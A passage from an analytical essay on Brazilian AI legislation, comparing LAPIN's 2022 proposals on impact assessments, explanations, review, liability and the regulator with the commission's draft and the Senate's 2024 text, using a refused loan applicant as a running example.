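LAPIN proposed keeping trade secrets in the assessments confidential, but its articles do not specify who decides what counts as one. If companies decide, a lender could withhold the error rates that a rejected applicant would most want to see. The regulator would presumably still have the full text, since it would run the repository.

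### LAPIN's 2023 report

Picolo and Laranjeira reviewed the 2023 report, which keeps the eight steps and adopts the commission's term, "algorithmic impact assessment". Lemos and colleagues add a fourth actor, the provider, who makes a system available for others to operate. They tell assessors to judge risks from the point of view of the people affected and to consider scenarios that include unintended uses.

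They also work through the example of software that removes hate speech from a social network. The software may delete legitimate posts by mistake, which threatens freedom of expression, so they suggest that a person review removals. The assessor must also weigh the limits on users' speech against the rights of people harmed by hate speech.

The example goes wrong at the second step, where Lemos and colleagues give the system's purpose as sharing information and conclude that this is legal. That is the purpose of the social network, but the software is meant to remove posts. They therefore never examine when the company may legally remove them.

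### The commission's draft and the Senate's text

By the time LAPIN published this report, the commission had finished its draft, which has a section on impact assessments. Lemos and colleagues summarise its articles, which compare with LAPIN's as follows.

| | LAPIN's proposed articles, 2022 | Commission's draft, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | High-risk uses; mandatory if a general condition and a specific risk both apply | All systems classified as high risk |
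| Who assesses | Developer or deployer | Qualified professionals with functional independence; an outside team where the regulator requires it |
| How often | At five moments, with reviews at least yearly | Throughout the system's life; the regulator may set how often to update |
| Public participation | Comments from interested or affected outsiders | Consultation of interested parties, which may be simplified |
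| Publication | The assessment, except trade secrets; in full for public bodies | The conclusions, except trade secrets |

The commission's draft does more than LAPIN's proposals to prevent companies from assessing their own systems too leniently. It requires independent assessors, lets the regulator reclassify a system, and provides for penalties if the supplier's preliminary assessment is false or incomplete. It is less specific about timing, and it provides for publishing only the conclusions. The bill filed in 2023 also provided for a public database of high-risk AI, according to Gomes's *Parecer* (2024).

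The rules on participation are unclear. Article 25 of the commission's draft calls for consultation, but Article 26 requires companies to describe the participation of affected groups "if it occurred". A company could read this as permission to skip consultation.

As a precaution, Article 24 requires assessors to also consider early, incomplete or speculative evidence where a system could cause harm that is irreversible or hard to reverse. For example, assessors of software that ranks patients for intensive care could not ignore a doctor's suspicion that it disadvantaged some patients merely because nobody had proved it.

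Gomes lists a tougher proposal, Senator Paulo Paim's amendment to an earlier AI bill, PL 872/2021. It would require anyone using AI in public or consumer services to first study its effect on jobs and prove that it benefits society. LAPIN included employment among the values to assess, but did not propose requiring companies to prove a benefit to society.

The commission's draft would have required the lender to do a full assessment. The text that the Senate passed in 2024 makes the preliminary assessment optional and leaves credit scoring off the high-risk list, so the lender could probably avoid a full assessment unless a regulator added credit scoring to the list.

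## Rights of affected people, liability and the regulator

An impact assessment helps a lender understand its own system, but an applicant it rejects still needs to know why. LAPIN devoted one chapter to transparency and another to liability for harm. At the April hearing, Laranjeira also proposed a way to enforce the law.

### Transparency for different people

Picolo and colleagues did not think publishing source code would usually help. A social media user who wants to know why false stories keep appearing would learn little from the platform's code. An expert auditing facial recognition might need both the code and the training photographs, to see whether some groups are missing. Too much information can also hide what matters, a problem the researchers Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford call "strategic opacity".

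LAPIN wanted a law that allowed different answers to five questions. For example, two people might need very different information about the same credit-scoring model.

| Question | Applicant refused a loan | Auditor looking for discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the information? | Someone without technical training | A data scientist |
| In what form? | A short explanation in plain language | Technical documents and access for testing |
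| For what purpose? | To contest the refusal | To compare errors across groups |
| Which information? | Her own data and what decided the result | Training data and results for many applicants |
| What kind of system? | Credit scoring, where a mistake can cost her a loan | Credit scoring, where income data can hide bias |

The information could include the energy a system uses and the origin of its hardware. LAPIN lists code last because it is often a trade secret and seldom useful.

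Ana Paula Bialer wanted companies to disclose only a system's general criteria. According to Senado Federal's record of the April hearing, she said that people were already using the LGPD, sometimes in bad faith, to demand details that an ordinary person could not understand. She also argued that more detail about AI could expose trade secrets and help people get around systems that protect others. Her last point is strong for fraud detection, since a thief who knows which purchases trigger a check can avoid them. It is weaker for loans, because an applicant who learns that an unpaid debt counted against her, and pays it, becomes a safer customer.

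LAPIN argued that trade secrecy could not excuse a company from giving meaningful information, because the pharmaceutical industry also has very valuable secrets yet is less opaque than AI.

### Four channels

The first channel LAPIN proposed is a public register, kept by the state, of all AI systems used in Brazil or on people there. LAPIN modelled it on the register in the European Commission's proposal, which covered high-risk systems. Entries would describe a system's data, parameters, human oversight and energy use, as well as the education of the people who labelled the data and built the system, and possibly the minority groups they belong to. Picolo and colleagues recognised that this could expose workers' sensitive data, but did not resolve the problem. The register would also list spam filters and spell-checkers, so LAPIN's own warning about too much information applies to it.

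Published impact assessments are the second channel, and explanations to affected people and groups are the third. LAPIN wanted each explanation to suit the recipient's digital literacy and regional, cultural and social background. Regulators, auditors, researchers, civil society organisations and affected people could obtain more detail through the fourth channel. The regulator could audit a system itself or authorise one of the others to do it. Systems used by public authorities would be transparent by default, as under a 2016 French law.

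LAPIN defended outside access by pointing to harms that independent researchers and civil society had uncovered. In one case, COMPAS, American software that predicts reoffending, wrongly rated far more Black people than white people as high risk. That case supports access to results more than access to code, because the ProPublica journalists who studied COMPAS never saw its formula and instead compared its scores with people's later criminal records.

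Dora Kaufman, a researcher at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo, told the commission that nobody could fully audit such systems. Their opacity is inherent in the technique, and a system that complies at launch may stop complying as new data come in. She suggested auditing the training data and the variables that developers choose, where she thought much of the harm began. That is a workable minimum, but auditing only these could miss bias that appears in use.

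### What a refused applicant would receive

LAPIN suggested wording for six articles of the law, one on explanations and five on impact assessments. Picolo and colleagues drew on amendments to the EU's AI Act for the article on explanations, which they called preliminary. Those amendments were published on 13 June 2022, less than three weeks before they sent their text.

The article covers any decision that AI makes or assists, if it has legal effects on a person or group or affects their interests in some way. The explanation must come with the decision, without anyone having to ask for it. Suppose the lender from the earlier example refuses a loan to a street vendor. It would have to tell her:

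- what part the model played and how far its score influenced the refusal;
- the criteria, the main parameters with their relative weights, and the general logic;
- which information about her the model used, including anything it inferred, such as an unstable income from irregular deposits;
- the group in which the model placed her, if it did so;
- whether people in similar circumstances got the same decision and, if not, why she was treated differently;
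- in what circumstances the decision could have been different;
- her rights, including the right to complain to a supervisory authority.

The sixth item is a counterfactual explanation. Suppose the lender approves scores of 600 or more, and the vendor has 580. The lender changes one fact in her file at a time and runs the model again. With R$200 more in monthly income, she scores 590 and is still refused. Without an unpaid bill of R$400, she scores 610. The lender can tell her that she would have been approved without the bill, and if she has already paid it, she knows what to contest.

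Several changes might bring the vendor to 600, and LAPIN's article does not specify which the lender must report. A lender could mention the bill and leave out a factor that would embarrass it. The counterfactual also shows only that the bill mattered, and the vendor may still think it unfair to refuse her a loan because of R$400.

The law professor Luca Belli, who spoke on the same panel as Laranjeira, warned against requiring explanations that developers cannot give. He said that a developer whose algorithm has 50,000 variables may not know how to explain a result, and that a law demanding such an explanation would be useless. LAPIN's article is open to this objection because it requires the company to indicate "each of the parameters" behind the decision. The counterfactual is easier to provide, since the lender only has to run the model again. Belli still thought explanations worth requiring,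 but he wanted public bodies to turn the duty into specific technical instructions and tests, as a Chinese state research institute had begun to do.

The article also fits poorly with LAPIN's case for flexibility. A company would have to give nearly the same information to someone refused a discount coupon as to someone refused a mortgage. Laranjeira had suggested in April that the regulator should decide case by case what information to require, within clear limits, which would have suited minor decisions like the coupon better.

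Bialer opposed putting detailed rights in the law because the law would cover such different uses of AI. Her examples were antibiotics and foods developed entirely with AI, where discrimination is a remote concern. But LAPIN's right to an explanation arises only when a decision affects someone's interests, so it would rarely apply to a laboratory searching for an antibiotic.

### Contesting the decision

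The vendor would rely on article 20 of the LGPD to have the refusal reconsidered. The article lets people request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing of their personal data, including decisions about their credit profile. But if an employee signed the refusal, the lender could argue that the decision was not solely automated. Article 20 also doesn't require a human reviewer, so the lender could have another program review her file.

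LAPIN called the right to review fundamental but didn't include it in its suggested wording. If an employee made the final decision with the model's help, the vendor would still be entitled to an explanation but might have no right to a review.

LAPIN's second argument could close this gap. Picolo and colleagues argued that the Constitution's guarantee of due process binds private developers and deployers as well as the state, because companies can also threaten fundamental rights. On that view, the vendor could demand a fair procedure whether or not article 20 applied.

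Brazil's Supreme Court had accepted a version of this argument in 2005, ruling that a composers' association could not expel a member without letting him defend himself. But unlike an ordinary lender, the association had a semi-public role in collecting copyright income. An article in the bill would have given the vendor firmer protection than this ruling. LAPIN didn't mention the case or set out what a fair procedure would involve, such as a deadline or a human reviewer.

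In Senado Federal's record of 12 May, Jamila Venturini, of the digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales, uses the emergency aid that Brazil paid during the pandemic, in 2020 and 2021, to show what can happen without a review. An algorithm decided who received the money. According to research by the centre InternetLab, there was no human review or administrative appeal, so people turned to the courts and overloaded them. Some people were excluded because of outdated databases or registration errors. A review process costs money, but the lack of one in this case created extra work for judges and a burden for people who urgently needed the aid.

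### Who pays for the harm

PL 21/2020 made fault-based liability the general rule, so a victim would have to prove that someone was negligent or meant to cause harm. Strict liability requires proof only of the harm and its cause. LAPIN objected to the bill's general rule, arguing that a victim often cannot tell human error from the normal working of a system that learns.

One of LAPIN's examples is a smoke detector in a smart home that stays silent because of a software error. To prove the defect, the family would need an expert to study the code and how it works with the hardware. A weaker example is Gaak, a robot in a 2002 experiment with "predator" and "prey" robots at an English science centre, which escaped from its arena and reached the car park. LAPIN presented this as behaviour that nobody had programmed, but staff had left the robot unattended for 15 minutes, so a court could easily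 have found negligence.

Picolo and colleagues proposed a "multiple system" of liability rather than strict liability for everything. The rule would depend on the type of AI, its autonomy and risk, the people involved and their legal relationship. A consumer, an employee and a business customer might therefore have different claims over the same product.

They also criticised PL 21/2020's clause on consumers, which kept the strict liability that the consumer code already imposed but limited each company's liability to its actual part in the harm. LAPIN asked the commission to delete the bill's liability rules and let existing law adapt, and it offered no replacement text. Its recommendation cites item IV of the article, but the chapter's argument concerns item VI, so the number is probably an error.

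Law professors Anderson Schreiber and Caitlin Mulholland had made similar arguments in a panel on 13 May, covered by another Senado Federal record. Schreiber compared a single rule for AI to a single rule for every use of medicine. Both pointed out that the Civil Code already imposes strict liability for activities that create unusual risk. On 12 May, Bruno Miragem had asked for a law that set criteria within each existing regime instead of one general rule.

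Ivar Hartmann made a more definite proposal. He called strict liability on its own the worst path, because AI is unpredictable by design and the law should demand careful procedures instead of guaranteed results. Under his plan, a company that adopted specific good practices and had a regulator check them would be exempt from strict liability, even towards consumers, but would still have to pay if a victim proved fault.

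Hartmann and LAPIN disagree about who should bear a loss that no careful company could have prevented. If the maker of the smoke detector had followed every approved practice, Hartmann's plan would require the family to prove fault, and they would probably get nothing, although existing consumer law could already make the maker pay. His plan would also give companies a reason to adopt good practices and let them know what liability they faced. LAPIN's approach protects the family better, but neither the family nor the maker could be sure which liability rule applied until a judge chose one.

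LAPIN also rejected the claim that strict liability discourages innovation. It argued that earlier technologies had spread under such rules while the market absorbed the cost. It gave no figures, and a large manufacturer can divide the cost of a lawsuit over many more sales than a startup can.

### The regulator

The submission refers to a supervisory authority without designing one. Laranjeira had described his model for one in April, based on responsive regulation and its pyramid of sanctions. He did not list the pyramid's steps, but if a lender sent every rejected applicant the same vague paragraph, the regulator might first explain what was missing and agree a date for correcting it. If nothing changed, it might issue a formal warning, then impose a fine, and finally suspend the lender's model. Most lenders would presumably comply at the first step if they believed that suspension was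 possible.

Laranjeira thought dialogue suited AI because a regulator can't know in advance what each kind of system should disclose. But a company could use the dialogue to stall while it keeps refusing loans.

Bialer also supported responsive regulation, but by this she meant a law that encouraged self-regulation through codes of conduct and certification, with some command and control if that failed. Following a code might be a condition for public funding. Laranjeira wanted binding rights and duties from the start, with flexibility in how the regulator enforced them. Under Bialer's version, the vendor's right to an explanation might depend on whether her lender had signed a code.

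They disagreed more openly about who should regulate. Laranjeira proposed a central body to coordinate the sectoral regulators, certifiers and auditors, because their decisions might otherwise conflict or leave gaps. He said the data protection authority could take on this role if the government changed the authority's structure and legal status. He added that AI raises many questions beyond data protection. A council drawn from several sectors and disciplines would advise the regulator on matters such as what counts as a trade secret and how to measure accuracy.

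Hartmann preferred a new, independent AI agency that would have lawyers who understood statistics and data science and could also advise other regulators. Bialer doubted that Brazil could find the money and staff, or that one body could understand health care, electricity and telecommunications. She would have let the health and telecommunications agencies each set up its own forum. Kaufman agreed with the sectoral approach, because an agency that already knows its field only has to learn about AI.

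Bialer and Kaufman have a good case where a sector already has a strong regulator; the central bank, for example, knows more about lending than a new AI agency would. But no comparable agency supervises ordinary landlords or recruiters, so software that ranks tenants or job applicants could escape supervision. Laranjeira's model covers those cases and keeps the agencies' expertise. He didn't say whether the central body could overrule an agency, and without that power, that body might be unable to settle the conflicts that worried him.

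### What the bill kept

The commission and the Senate took different positions on most of these questions.

| | LAPIN, 2022 | Commission's draft, 2022 | Senate's text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Automatic, for any decision affecting someone's interests | On request, for any system, within 15 days, with one extension | For high-risk systems, subject to trade secrets |
| Contestation and human review | LGPD and due process; no article proposed | For decisions with significant effects, whatever the system's risk | For high-risk systems |
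| Public register | All systems | High-risk systems | High-risk systems |
| Liability | Depends on the case | Strict for high risk; presumed fault for other systems | Civil and consumer law, with criteria for choosing the rule |
| Authority | Central coordinator, possibly the data protection authority (Laranjeira) | An authority chosen by the government | Data protection authority, coordinating sectoral agencies |

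The commission's draft would have given the vendor much of the explanation LAPIN wanted, but only if she asked for it. The lender would then have had to tell her about the model's logic, its role in the decision, her data and how to contest the result. The draft did not require a counterfactual or a comparison with similar applicants. On human review, it went further than LAPIN's wording but made an exception where review was demonstrably impossible.

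The Senate limited these rights to high-risk systems, which largely resolved Marcela Mattiuzzo's objection in October 2023 that people had the same rights against every system. Because credit scoring is off the high-risk list, the vendor would lose the bill's rights to explanation and review and would have to rely on article 20 of the LGPD, despite its gaps.

The Senate moved towards LAPIN's position on liability. The commission had rejected the fault rule in PL 21/2020 but fixed new rules in advance, including presumed fault, under which a company must prove that it was not to blame. The Senate's text leaves the choice of liability rule to existing law and requires courts to consider the system's autonomy, its risk and the nature of the parties, which are close to LAPIN's criteria. It also requires judges to reverse the burden of proof when the way a system works makes proof too hard for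 the victim. This would help the family with the silent smoke detector even if a court applied a fault rule.

The Senate's choice of regulator resembles Laranjeira's model too. The data protection authority would coordinate the sectoral agencies and cover areas that have no regulator, with a committee of experts to advise.

The Chamber has not yet produced a version to compare with these. On 1 October 2026 it was still discussing the bill, with 37 others attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

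TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) reported in June that a science and technology committee in Congress had approved a separate bill on the rights of AI consumers. The bill includes a right to human review of automated decisions and requires transparency and audits for discrimination. If it became law and covered lending, the vendor might regain human review as a consumer, whatever PL 2338/2023 said about credit scoring.
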